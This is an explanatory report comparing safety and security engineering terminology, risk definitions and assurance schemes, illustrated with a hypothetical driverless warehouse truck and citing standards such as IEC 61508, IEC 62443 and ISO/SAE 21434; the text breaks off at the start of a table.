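# Differences in Terminology and Organisation between Safety Engineering and Security Engineering

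## What separates safety engineering from security engineering?

Safety engineering aims to prevent a system from causing harm, traditionally harm from accidents, faults and design errors, while security engineering aims to protect a system and its data from deliberate attack. On a railway, a safety engineer asks how a signalling fault could put two trains on the same track, while a security engineer asks who could get into the signalling computers and what they could do there.

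The two disciplines have separate histories. Safety engineering developed around hazardous technologies such as power stations, chemical works and transport. Organisations in these fields built their defences on the lessons of earlier incidents, as Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). Security long meant protecting states against other states. Until the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulation and management in civilian industry dealt much less with security than with accidents. *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes* (Ruault, Kolski and colleagues, 2016) traces computer security to the armed forces' need to exchange information securely.

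Safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, as Paul (2015) notes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*. For decades safety engineers could do good work without thinking about attackers, because the computers that ran a plant had no connection to the outside. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, describes how that changed as railways moved towards radio-based train control, suppliers of offshore safety equipment needed remote access to it, and cars came to contain many networked computers. An outsider can now reach machinery that can kill people. The two professions still stayed apart. As early as 2003 SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that safety and security engineers interacted too little and used different terms and processes.

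### One truck, two analyses

A hypothetical driverless truck can illustrate the difference. It carries pallets between the racking and the loading dock of a warehouse where people also walk. A camera at the front sends pictures to a pedestrian detector, a program that marks every person it finds and gives each mark a score between 0 and 1. When a score passes a set threshold and the person is in the truck's path, the controller brakes. A fleet server sends the truck orders over a wireless link. Technicians access the truck's software through a service port, and every few months the supplier sends a new version of the detector over the network. Some of the pictures that the trucks record on site go back to the supplier, where contractors label them as training data for the next version.

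The detector is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. It is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A training program adjusted those numbers until the network's marks agreed with the ones people had made around pedestrians in many thousands of pictures. The braking rule, by contrast, is ordinary code that a reviewer can read line by line. Even with no defect that a technician could repair, the detector can miss somebody crouching behind a pallet because the training pictures held few people in that position. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, likewise points out that the limited performance of a vehicle's perception system can create a safety risk without any hardware fault, and that the same system can create a security risk if somebody breaks in remotely or tampers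 with the training data.

Some of the truck's safety comes from features unrelated to computing, such as rounded edges and a low centre of gravity. Functional safety is the part that depends on electronic or software functions working correctly. Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* quotes the definition in IEC 61508, the general standard on the subject, which also defines functional safety by the "correct functioning" of safety-related systems and other measures that reduce risk. Braking for pedestrians is a matter of functional safety and depends on the learned detector.

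A safety engineer leads the hazard analysis, the procedure for finding what could cause harm and rating the risk, usually in meetings with the truck's designers, its future operators and somebody who knows the building. They start by writing down what the truck does, how fast, with what load and near whom. Then they ask how each function could go wrong. The truck could fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake too late, or brake when nobody is there, in which case the load may slide off. They then consider each failure in specific situations, because late braking that is harmless in an empty aisle may kill someone at the blind corner by the dock.

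The team rates each combination. In the scheme of the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which Ruault and colleagues reproduce, the team picks one of five likelihoods, from frequent to improbable, and one of four severities, from negligible to catastrophic. A grid combines the two into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. If the risk is too high, the team sets a requirement, such as slower driving near the dock or another kind of sensor to back up the camera, and rates the risk again with the measure in place. The team records the hazards, their ratings and the requirements that address them in a hazard log or, in the car industry, a hazard analysis and risk assessment.

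A security engineer from the supplier or a consultancy leads the threat analysis, in which a team works out how somebody could attack the system and rates the risk. The software developers and whoever runs the warehouse network also take part. The team first lists the things worth protecting, which security engineers call assets. The truck's assets include its brake commands, the file that holds the trained detector, the pictures of workers, and the truck's ability to do its job. For each asset, the team asks what would happen if it lost its confidentiality (somebody reads it without permission), integrity (somebody changes it) or availability (somebody blocks it). One entry might describe an attacker swapping the detector file for one that ignores people.

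The team next works out the routes an attacker could take. The attacker might buy a technician's password, plug a laptop into the service port and install the file, if the truck does not check the file's digital signature, a code that proves who issued it. Engineers often draw such routes as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways to reach it branching out below. They rate each route for the damage it would cause and for attack feasibility, which is how easy the attack would be given the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge required. Security analysis uses feasibility where the hazard analysis uses likelihood. Kriaa explains that probabilities are less accepted in security because hazards are fairly stable over time, so records of past accidents help to predict them, while an attack depends on the skills and motives of a person the analyst usually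 does not know. The team then decides what to do about each risk (require signed files, close accounts, seal the port) and records all of this in a threat analysis and risk assessment, from which it derives the security requirements.

Kriaa cites earlier work by Eames and Moffett that gives the same stages for safety and security engineering: study the system, analyse the risk, and choose countermeasures. But the safety team starts from a list of functions, which leads it to the brake that acts too late, while the security team starts from a list of assets, which leads it to the password for the service port. Neither list requires anyone to record that a stolen password can make the brake act late.

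The resulting requirements can also conflict. Ruault and colleagues take an example from the French engineer Piètre-Cambacédès. In an accident, safety requires a building's doors to be open so that people can get out, but security requires them to be closed to keep intruders out. The truck's stop button poses a similar problem because any bystander must be able to press it, including someone who wants to halt work in the warehouse.

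### Two ways to draw the line

Official definitions only partly separate the two fields. Zhao cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Zhao also cites ISO/IEC 27000, which defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first definition does not mention accidents and the second does not mention attackers. Read literally, Guide 51 therefore covers a worker run over by a hijacked truck, and ISO/IEC 27000 covers a file corrupted by a faulty disk. *ISO 25010*, the international standard on the quality of software products, is closer to ordinary usage. It defines safety as avoiding states that endanger life, health, property or the environment, and its definition of security includes defence against malicious actors. But it also counts data integrity as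 part of security, and this includes protection from changes caused by "computer error".

Bieder and Pettersen Gould find two distinctions between safety and security in the academic literature. The first is based on cause, with safety dealing with accidents and security with malice. The second is based on the direction of harm. Safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. Zhao takes this second distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds that it is not a complete definition.

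The two rules agree for many events on the truck. If the detector misses a crouching worker and the truck hits them, this is a safety matter under both rules, because the cause is accidental and the harm goes outwards. If a criminal gang locks up the fleet server and demands a ransom, it is a security matter under both, because the cause is malicious and the harm goes inwards.

For other events, cause and direction give different classifications. Suppose an attacker sends the truck a false update that raises the detector's threshold, so that it ignores all but the most obvious people, and the truck then hits someone. This is a security matter by cause, but a safety matter by direction, because the truck harmed a person near it. Zhao describes nearly the same case, in which an update changes a perception threshold, as first a security threat, but one that defeats the claim that the vehicle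 is safe. Now suppose that a leaking roof ruins the truck's electronics. This is a safety matter by cause, because nobody intended harm. By direction it is a security matter, because the surroundings damaged the system, although few security engineers would expect to handle it.

The rule about cause fits the engineers' methods better. An attacker may study the inspection schedule and strike the day after the inspector's visit, whereas a brake failure from wear involves no such planning. Menon and Vidalis attribute the fields' different methods of assessing threats and criteria for accepting risks to this difference between malicious attack and accidental failure. But the rule does not clearly classify deliberate acts that are not meant to cause harm, such as a warehouse worker putting tape over a camera because the truck keeps stopping. Zhao lists "foreseeable misuse" as a source of safety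 risk and "misuse" as a source of security risk, and the tape could go under either.

Some engineers would drop the distinction and define safety as freedom from loss, whatever the cause, which makes security a branch of safety. This definition is consistent, and it would put a false update and a leaking roof on the same list of causes. But the two kinds of work would still need separate names, because finding a stolen password and finding a blind corner take different skills.

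*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) applies both rules at once. SEMA is named after its two axes, System vs. Environment and Malicious vs. Accidental. A system can harm its environment, be harmed by it, or harm itself. Each of these can happen maliciously or accidentally, which gives a grid of six cells, and the truck can provide an example for each.

| Direction of harm | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
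|---|---|---|
| Surroundings harm the truck | A forklift driver reverses into the truck and knocks its camera out of line | An intruder with a stolen password disables the truck through the fleet server |
| The truck harms itself | A software error overcharges the battery and ruins it | Code that a contractor hid in the software before delivery erases the truck's map |
| The truck harms its surroundings | The detector misses a crouching worker and the truck hits them | After an attacker has raised the detector's threshold, the truck hits a worker |

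Almost everyone would call the bottom left cell safety and the top right cell security. Usage varies for the other four. Many engineers would class the forklift and the battery under reliability rather than safety or security. The raised threshold belongs in two cells, since the attacker first harms the truck by altering it and the truck then harms the worker. The grid is useful for placing each step, but it does not show which team should follow the whole chain.

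How an incident is classified also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is a single truck, the fleet server is part of its surroundings, and a faulty order from the server that damages the truck goes in the top row. If the system is the whole fleet, including the server, the same event counts as the system harming itself. Two teams that agree on every definition can therefore classify the same incident differently if one draws the boundary around the truck and the other around the fleet.

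Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet meant SEMA more as a tool for exposing what people already mean by "safety" and "security" than as a new definition. They placed the definitions used in three sectors (the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) on SEMA's grid and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Power grid engineers, for instance, call a network secure when it can lose a line or a generator without collapsing, whether the cause is a storm or sabotage. A security engineer from a telephone company could discuss security with them for some time before anyone noticed the difference in meaning. They argue that clearing up such differences early in design saves time and makes the coverage of risks more complete. This is plausible, although comparing definitions cannot by itself show how much time a project would save.

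Distinguishing safety from security by how harm comes about goes back at least to 1992, when Burns, McDermid and Dobson published *On the Meaning of Safety and Security*. They called a system safety-critical if its failure could do people immediate, direct harm, and security-critical if its failure could enable other people to do harm or make it easier for them. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (Paul, 2016), a chronological review of research on joint work between the two fields, includes these definitions among its earliest entries.

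If the truck fails to brake, it causes harm directly, whatever the cause of the failure. A failure that exposes the delivery schedule on the internet hurts nobody by itself, but a thief could use the schedule to find out when valuable pallets will be at the dock. This test classifies failures by how they lead to harm, whereas the rule about cause classifies them by motive. Under this test, a programming mistake can therefore cause a security failure, and a malicious update can cause a safety failure. SEMA keeps the distinction based on the path of harm and treats motive as a separate axis.

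### One word for both, or two that trade places

English has separate words for safety and security, but many languages use one word for both. Kriaa gives the examples of German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*, whose speakers have to add a qualifier or rely on context. Zhao describes the same situation in Chinese, where *anquan* covers both. The official Chinese titles of several national vehicle standards use *anquan* where the English titles have "cybersecurity", and Chinese engineers also use it in their term for functional safety. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. English readers took this as a change of mission, but Chinese usage would render both "safety" and "security" in these names as *anquan*. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word familiar from the guarding of embassies and officials,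 for security.

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but engineers disagree about which means safety and which means security. Ruault and colleagues use *sûreté* for accidental risks and *sécurité* for malicious ones, as does Kriaa in the French summary of the thesis. In a glossary on the protection of industrial sites, Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopaedia, uses *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in *sûreté nucléaire*, which means nuclear safety. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) records another solution, which is to use *sécurité* for both, with *sécurité innocuité* (harmlessness) meaning safety and *sécurité confidentialité* meaning security. The paper notes that the second label is too narrow, because confidentiality is only one of the things that security protects.

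Translation then spreads the confusion. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification that covers safety requirements, safety analysis and safety measures during operation for learned components and other AI in vehicles. Its French title is *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité et intelligence artificielle*, which would lead a reader who follows the usage of Ruault and colleagues to expect a document about attackers.

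The English version of the Techniques de l'Ingénieur glossary translates *sûreté* as "safety", and so defines "safety", except in "nuclear safety", as protection against terrorism and malicious acts. Another English page from Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2019) traces both "safety" and "security" to Latin *securus*. This is true of the French words *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but English "safety" goes back to *salvus*. In the English text of Vallée's *Information security and safety for risk management*, "security" covers both random dangers and deliberate threats, which is neither the usual English sense nor the glossary's.

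These examples show that the word on a document is a poor guide to its subject, at least once the document has been translated. It is harder to say whether engineers make worse decisions as a result. Zhao argues that they can, using the example of the update that changes a perception threshold. A file for review states that a vehicle has countermeasures for every hazardous scenario its makers have identified, but an attacker who got past the signature check on updates could make that statement false. If the file describes every problem as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the hazard analysis is complete and never ask for a threat analysis or for evidence about the signatures. This is plausible, but the vehicle is hypothetical, and Zhao reports no real project in which a review went wrong this way.

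## What do hazard, threat, risk and harm mean in each discipline?

Standards usually open with a list of definitions, which helps determine what a team records. For example, a ruined battery belongs in the truck's hazard log if harm includes damage to property, but not if it means only injury to people.

Safety standards take their basic terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, and ISO 26262 covers functional safety in cars. In security, the ISO/IEC 27000 family covers any organisation's information, IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems, and ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, covers cars.

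Some of these definitions are easiest to find in other documents. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report numbered IEC TR 63069, covers using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together and reprints definitions from both. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary page, reproduces those of ISO 26262. ISO/IEC 27000 used to hold the vocabulary of its family, but the July 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), is "no longer a terminology document". *ISO/IEC 27000*, a commentary by the company IsecT, attributes the change to an ISO policy decision that left only a dozen terms in the standard. The latest edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the family's guidance on managing risk, defines threat (ISO/IEC, 2022).

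In shortened form, the definitions compare as follows.

| Term | Safety standards | Security standards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Guide 51 and IEC 61508: injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. ISO 26262: injury to people or damage to their health | ISO/IEC 27005: no entry, though its definition of threat mentions harm to an organisation. IEC 62443: "loss" and "consequence" in the definition of risk. ISO/SAE 21434: "damage scenario", rated for safety, financial, operational and privacy losses |
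| Hazard | Guide 51 and IEC 61508: potential source of harm. ISO 26262: potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour | ISO/IEC 27005: no entry |
| Threat | Guide 51: no entry | ISO/IEC 27005: potential cause of a security incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation. IEC 62443: in the definition of risk, something that exploits a vulnerability. ISO/SAE 21434: "threat scenario", which an attacker brings about |
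| Risk | Guide 51, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262: combination of the probability of harm and its severity | ISO/IEC 27005: effect of uncertainty on objectives. IEC 62443: expectation of loss, expressed as the probability that a given threat will exploit a given vulnerability with a given consequence. ISO/SAE 21434: combination of attack feasibility and impact |

### Whose losses count as harm

Safety standards define harm differently. The first edition of Guide 51 included health and property but left out the environment, which the current edition includes. ISO 26262 excludes both property and the environment. Suppose the truck hits a worker, ruins its own battery and spills battery fluid into a drain. All three are harm under Guide 51, but only the injury is harm under ISO 26262. The next edition of ISO 26262 may differ, since ISO was still drafting its vocabulary in March 2026.

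Information security uses "harm" in its everyday sense. The 2018 vocabulary of ISO/IEC 27000, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020) reissued, has entries for "attack" and "event" but none for "harm" or "hazard". ISO/IEC 27005 uses "harm to an organization" in its definition of threat. Under that definition, a competitor who copies the file containing the trained detector harms the supplier, although nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. This would not clearly be harm under any safety standard in the table, unless "damage to property" were read broadly enough to include copying a file.

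The definition of a countermeasure raises the same problem. IEC 62443 describes a countermeasure as something that reduces a threat, for example by minimising the harm it can cause. IEC TR 63069 reprints this definition beside those of IEC 61508 and adds a note that the words about harm do not relate to functional safety. Without the note, a safety engineer could mistake a backup of the warehouse's order data for a measure that protects people.

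ISO/SAE 21434 uses the term "damage scenario" for a bad outcome that an attack could cause. According to the standard, compromising an asset's integrity or another of its cybersecurity properties can lead to one or more damage scenarios. For example, if somebody alters the truck's brake commands, the damage scenario is that the truck fails to brake and hits a worker.

The team then rates how bad the scenario would be. 42how's *An Introduction to ISO/SAE 21434 Automotive Cybersecurity Standard (Part II)* (2021) explains that the rating covers safety, financial, operational and privacy losses, and does not depend on how the attacker got in. The truck that fails to brake would rate low for privacy but high for safety, and probably high for financial and operational losses too, because the warehouse would have to close the aisle. A leak of the workers' pictures would rate high for privacy and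 low for safety.

This part of the method resembles a hazard analysis, since a safety engineer also rates the severity of an injury separately from its cause. The standard also resembles safety engineering in considering losses to road users. SAE Update (2021), a newsletter from the American engineering society that co-published the standard, describes the analysis as a way to determine how far a threat scenario can affect them. ISO/IEC 27005 focuses on losses to the organisation instead. A team that follows ISO/SAE 21434 should therefore record an injury that an attack could cause, whereas a team that reads ISO/IEC 27005 narrowly might record the same event as a lawsuit.

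### Is a threat a kind of hazard?

Engineers relate hazard and threat in at least three ways. Some treat a threat as a kind of hazard, others treat it as a cause of a hazard, and some see no need for two words. Published definitions support all three positions.

A threat is arguably a kind of hazard under Guide 51, which defines a hazard broadly as a potential source of harm. A thief with a technician's password fits that definition if the thief could make the truck hit somebody. CIPedia's *Hazard*, an entry in an online glossary on protecting power, water, transport and other critical infrastructure, quotes an Australian government definition of hazard that expressly includes threats. But it also quotes a British government definition that limits hazards to accidental or natural events, which excludes deliberate attacks.

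Some threats are not hazards, even under Guide 51's broad definition of harm. Somebody who might steal pictures of workers is a threat under ISO/IEC 27005, but the theft would not injure anyone or damage any property. A team that treated every threat as a kind of hazard would have to drop this one from its list or widen its definition of harm.

Calling a threat a cause of a hazard works better for machines. On the truck, the threat is that somebody will install a false update, the hazard is a detector that ignores people, and the harm is an injured worker. IEC TS 63074, a specification on the security of machines' safety controls, follows this order (IEC, 2023). It describes security threats that exploit vulnerabilities and can leave a machine unable to maintain safe operation. The order also helps the teams share results, because the safety engineer can enter the false update in the hazard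 log as another cause of late braking.

However, a threat to privacy may cause no hazard at all, and a safety failure can create an opportunity for a thief. For example, if a fault makes the truck stop in an unwatched aisle, its load becomes easier to steal. An analysis that lists threats only as causes of hazards has nowhere to record this case.

CIPedia suggests that the two definitions are so similar that the words may not need to be distinguished. Its example is a flood on the Elbe that destroys a bridge, breaks a dike and stops a water treatment plant. Either word fits this case well, because nobody intends the damage. The distinction matters when somebody does, since a saboteur could choose to attack the bridge and the dike on the same night.

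A "threat" can also be unintentional. The draft of the new ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists human error, fire, flood and climate change among the sources of security threats, as well as espionage and sabotage. A leaking roof above the fleet server could therefore be listed as a hazard in the hazard analysis and as a threat in the threat analysis.

ISO/IEC 27005 offers a way around the problem with the term "risk source", which can be human, environmental or technical. A human source can be intentional or unintentional. A team could use this one term for roofs, thieves and worn brakes, provided it always recorded whether somebody meant to cause the event. CIPedia's suggestion is reasonable under that condition, because an analysis needs the information about intent, whichever term it uses.

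Guide 51 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. In the earlier example, the worker's taping over an annoying camera seems readily predictable, so the safety team should consider it even though the act is deliberate. It is harder to say whether password theft is also "readily predictable human behaviour". Under IEC TR 63069, the question does not need an answer, because foreseeable misuse falls under safety and malevolent or unauthorised actions fall under security.

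### Average loss or probability

In *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again* (2017), a message to a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin argued that IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 use "risk" for two different kinds of quantity. IEC 61508 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Combining them usually means multiplying them, so the result is something like an expected loss, in units such as euros or injuries. IEC 62443 defines risk as the probability that a threat will exploit a vulnerability with some consequence, which is a number between 0 and 1 with no units.

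Ladkin was responding to a committee draft that set the two definitions side by side. The committee explained the difference by saying that consequences in safety always relate to harm, while those of a security incident may be unknown and more often concern business, money or operations. This difference is real and matches the definitions of harm above, but Ladkin is right that it does not explain why one definition yields a loss and the other a probability.

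The wording of IEC 62443 is less clear than Ladkin's summary, because it begins with "expectation of loss". In probability theory, an expectation is an average. To find it, one multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + ...

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each L is the loss it brings. Ladkin's glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*, defines risk this way and traces the idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. On this reading, IEC 62443 defines risk as an average loss but expresses it as a probability, which cannot have a unit such as euros. The definition is consistent if "expectation" has its everyday sense, a loss that somebody expects. It then describes a probability, as Ladkin argued, but the reader has to choose that interpretation.

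An example with invented numbers can show what the choice affects. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that an intruder uses the truck's service port to install a false update and a worker is injured as a result. The loss would be €2 million, including compensation and the closure of the warehouse. Suppose there is also a 1 in 50 chance each year that an intruder copies the delivery schedule, at a loss of €10,000.

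| Invented event | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| False update, worker injured | 0.002 | €2,000,000 | €4,000 |
| Delivery schedule copied | 0.02 | €10,000 | €200 |

Under IEC 61508, with "combination" read as multiplication, the risk of the false update is €4,000 a year, twenty times that of the copied schedule. But under IEC 62443, as Ladkin reads it, the risk of the false update is 0.002, a tenth of that of the copied schedule.

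In practice, a competent security engineer would not put the schedule first. IEC 62443 ties each probability to a particular consequence, so the engineer would record "0.002, worker injured". The order goes wrong only if somebody copies the numbers into another list without their consequences, for instance when a company merges both teams' findings into one register and sorts them by a column headed "risk".

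Expressing expected loss in money means putting a price on injuries, which assumes that injuries and money are comparable. Many people reject that assumption. Ladkin's glossary does not require it, because it allows harm to be a list with separate entries for losses such as property damage, human deaths, animal deaths and extinct species. Risk is then a list with matching entries. The four kinds of loss in ISO/SAE 21434 suit this approach, since a team can keep the privacy and safety ratings separate without deciding how much lost privacy equals an injury. The glossary also warns against relying too heavily on averages, because many of the accidents that worry safety engineers are rare and extreme.

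Other definitions of risk differ mainly in wording. ISO/IEC 27005 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good, and calls the combination of consequences and likelihood the "level of risk". This second term is close to what Guide 51 calls "risk". The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27000 uses "risk" in both senses, one in its list of definitions and the other in its explanatory text.

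A 2016 European Union directive, since replaced, defined a risk as an identifiable circumstance or event that could harm the security of networks and information systems. Ladkin thought this was closest to how people in cybersecurity talk. They may say they have found three risks, whereas a safety engineer would say the risk is medium. Two colleagues can usually clear up this difference in a minute, but it is harder to resolve in a standard that has to serve both fields, and Ladkin doubted that this could be done.

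### Why an attacker changes the odds

In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the blind corner by the dock, these factors are how often people stand there, how often the truck fails to brake, and how often a person could step aside. A safety engineer could count or test each of these, at least roughly.

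An attacker can influence all three at once by waiting until somebody is at the corner, disabling the braking and choosing a moment when the person's back is turned. Figures from ordinary operation are of little use for estimating how likely this combination is.

Another invented example involves ordinary software. Suppose every stop command to the truck carries a reference number of 20 binary digits, and a programming mistake makes the controller ignore any command with one particular number. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible numbers. If the system assigns them at random, the controller ignores about one stop command in a million. In a fleet that sends two million stop commands a year, the failure would occur about twice a year.

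Now suppose an attacker learns the number from the code and sets it on the commands that the truck receives. The controller will ignore all of those commands. The mistake in the program is the same as before, but "one in a million" was the probability of the number coming up by chance, not the probability that the controller ignores a command carrying it.

Even a few attacks can cause more failures than chance does. If the attacker controls one stop command in 100,000, the fleet has 20 ignored commands a year from the attack and about two by chance. A tester who correctly measured the failure rate by sending random commands for a year would still underestimate the total by a factor of about eleven, because random testing cannot reveal how many commands an attacker could control.

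The same reasoning applies to the common safety measure of backing up one component with another of a different design. If two sensors each miss a person once in a thousand times and fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million times. Menon and Vidalis point out that a malicious threat can undermine this protection because it is targeted rather than accidental. An attacker may be able to disable both sensors through the controller they share. Similarly, a false update can reach forty trucks on the same morning, whereas their brake pads wear out at different times.

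Security engineers therefore have good reason to rate attack feasibility instead of frequency. In the example of the ignored commands, they would ask how hard it is to obtain the code, find the number and get it into a command. They can answer these questions even if nobody has ever attacked such a truck. A second sensor of a different design still has value because it may make the attack harder by adding a step.

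A frequency would also be unstable. Menon and Vidalis note that the likelihood of a successful attack changes with public knowledge of a weakness, the availability of patches and even the time of day. The likelihood also depends on the consequences, since a larger gain attracts more attackers. If the warehouse begins to store expensive medicines, both the loss from a hijacked truck and the chance of an attempted hijacking go up, whereas wear on a brake pad does not depend on the price of the load. An engineer who updates only the loss from a hijacking will therefore underestimate the risk.

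Feasibility does not account for whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, so an easy attack that benefits nobody can be rated high. A feasibility rating also has no natural conversion into failures per hour, which a safety engineer may need to show that the braking is reliable enough. A "high" feasibility and a "frequent" failure may occupy the same position on two grids but mean different things.

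Some security standards use probability. IEC 62443 includes the word in its definition of risk, and ISO/IEC 27005 uses "likelihood", which may be a measured frequency or somebody's judgement. So a number in a security analysis may be an expert's estimate, while a similar number in a hazard analysis comes from years of failure records. Anyone who combines the two should at least record the source of each.

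### Sixty terms with more than one definition

Safety and security standards also define many other terms in more than one way. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, counted around 60 terms with more than one definition in IEC 61508 and the IEC 62443 series, and judged that the definitions of about half of them differed moderately to significantly. A committee wrote IEC TR 63069 to help engineers use both standards. By Ladkin's count, its table of terms with multiple definitions lists only 12 terms, six of which have a single definition.

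The count comes from a critic who had commented on earlier drafts of the report, and the message does not list the 60 terms or explain what makes a difference "moderate". IEC 62443 also has many parts, written at different times, so some of the conflicts may be within the security series itself. IEEE SA (2023), the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, also found several definitions for many terms within functional safety, and warned that engineers could make mistakes by using one industry's definition in another. The number 60 is best taken as a sign that far more than a few terms conflict, even though practitioners interviewed by researchers agreed on definitions.

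Checking whether a change of definition would add or remove an entry in an analysis, or alter its rating, is a better guide than the count. Replacing "risk" with "level of risk" in ISO/IEC 27005 would do none of these. The two definitions of availability also give the same result for a fleet server that has crashed. One is based on whether an item can perform its function and the other on whether it can be accessed on demand, and the server is unavailable under both.

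"Integrity" is more troublesome. In ISO/IEC 27000 it means accuracy and completeness. Safety engineers speak of safety integrity levels, which Menon and Vidalis describe as grades that set how rigorously a component must be developed and checked, according to its importance for safety. If asked for "high integrity" in the truck's detector, a security engineer could sign the file so that nobody can change it unnoticed, which would not make the detector any better at finding crouching workers. A safety engineer could take the same request as a demand for more testing, which would not prevent anyone from replacing the detector.

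The definition of hazard in ISO 26262 can also change what a team records. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password uses the fleet server to order the truck to the dock at its highest permitted speed during a shift change. The order is correctly formatted, and the truck carries it out as designed. On a strict reading, ISO 26262 would not class this as a hazard because there is no malfunctioning behaviour, although the truck could still injure somebody. Guide 51's definition would include it, because a fast truck in a crowd is a potential source of harm with or without a malfunction.

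## What counts as assurance in each discipline?

Once the two teams have set their requirements for the truck, somebody has to judge whether it meets them. ISO/IEC 15026, a standard on assurance for systems and software, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) applies this definition to car security. A safety engineer could accept it too, but the two engineers make different claims. The safety engineer claims that the truck will brake for a person in its path, and can support this partly by counting failures. The security engineer claims that nobody without the supplier's key can install a detector. A year without a break-in is only weak evidence for this claim, because attackers may not have tried.

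### Failure rates, process and the safety case

IEC 61508 gives each safety function, such as a truck braking for pedestrians, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway, lists the range of failure rates permitted at each level. If the truck needs a function at least once a year, as it does braking, SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the truck needs the function less often, SIL 3 allows it to fail fewer than 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed.

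Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, so engineers usually calculate the rate from failure records for individual parts. This works for parts that wear out or break at random, but works badly for a mistake in the specification or the software, which every copy of the truck has from its first day. Lundteigen notes that failure rates leave out some types of failure and give engineers little guidance on writing software or choosing tools.

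A SIL therefore also sets how strict the development process must be. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends systematic checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language for SIL 3 and 4, but not for SIL 1 and 2. Nobody can convert a code check into failures per hour, so this evidence supports the claim about braking only indirectly.

The safety engineer brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The truck's safety case might have a claim for each hazard, supported by calculations, test reports and reviews. Paulitsch and Bloomfield describe safety cases as the foundation for developing safety-critical systems, and propose versions that also account for attacks.

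Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that the transparent argument needed for safety certification also gives attackers a clear picture of a system's weaknesses. If the truck's safety case explains that all braking passes through one controller, an attacker can use that explanation to decide what to disable, just as an assessor uses it to decide what to check. Johnson and Kelly contrast the openness that safety engineers value with security practice, where hiding information can be a legitimate protection.

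### Evaluation and testing by attack

Security engineers would like a failure rate too. Dale Peterson's *Security Assurance Levels Dream or Possible Reality* (2010) describes a hypothetical level that would give the expected rate at which attackers compromise a component, from which engineers could calculate a rate for the whole system. Uncertainty about attackers' motives makes such a rate hard to estimate, as it does for probabilities in a threat analysis, and Peterson adds that data on past compromises is lacking.

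Security engineers rely instead on how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product and tried to break into it. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators test the product against its specification, search public sources for known weaknesses and try some attacks, without needing the developer's help. At EAL2, they also study the design and the developer's own tests. At EAL4, they see part of the implementation, such as source code, and at EAL5 they expect the developer to describe the design in partly formal notation. ISO (2026) published a new edition of these levels in April 2026, which keeps all seven, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026).

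For the truck, evaluators might examine the software that checks signatures on updates and then try to make it accept an unsigned file. A higher EAL would mean they had examined this software more closely, but it would not add protection the supplier had left out, such as a seal on the service port.

IEC 62443 has four security levels (SLs), which describe the attacker that a system should withstand. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises them as ranging from accidental violations at SL 1 to a nation state at SL 4. Each level adds technical requirements. IEC distinguishes the level a part of a plant needs, given its risks, from the level a control system can provide. A fleet server capable of SL 3 will not give the warehouse SL 3 if the operator leaves its protections switched off.

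*Security Assurance Levels*, by Gilsinn and Schierholz, starts from the single number that safety engineers use and proposes a vector, or list of separate ratings, for security. A single number can hide security weaknesses, because a system may protect its data well and still be easy to shut down.

### What "level 3" means

The three scales have a level 3 in common, but only the one on the IEC 61508 scale comes with a failure rate.

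| Level | What engineers rate | What the level means | Failure-rate band |
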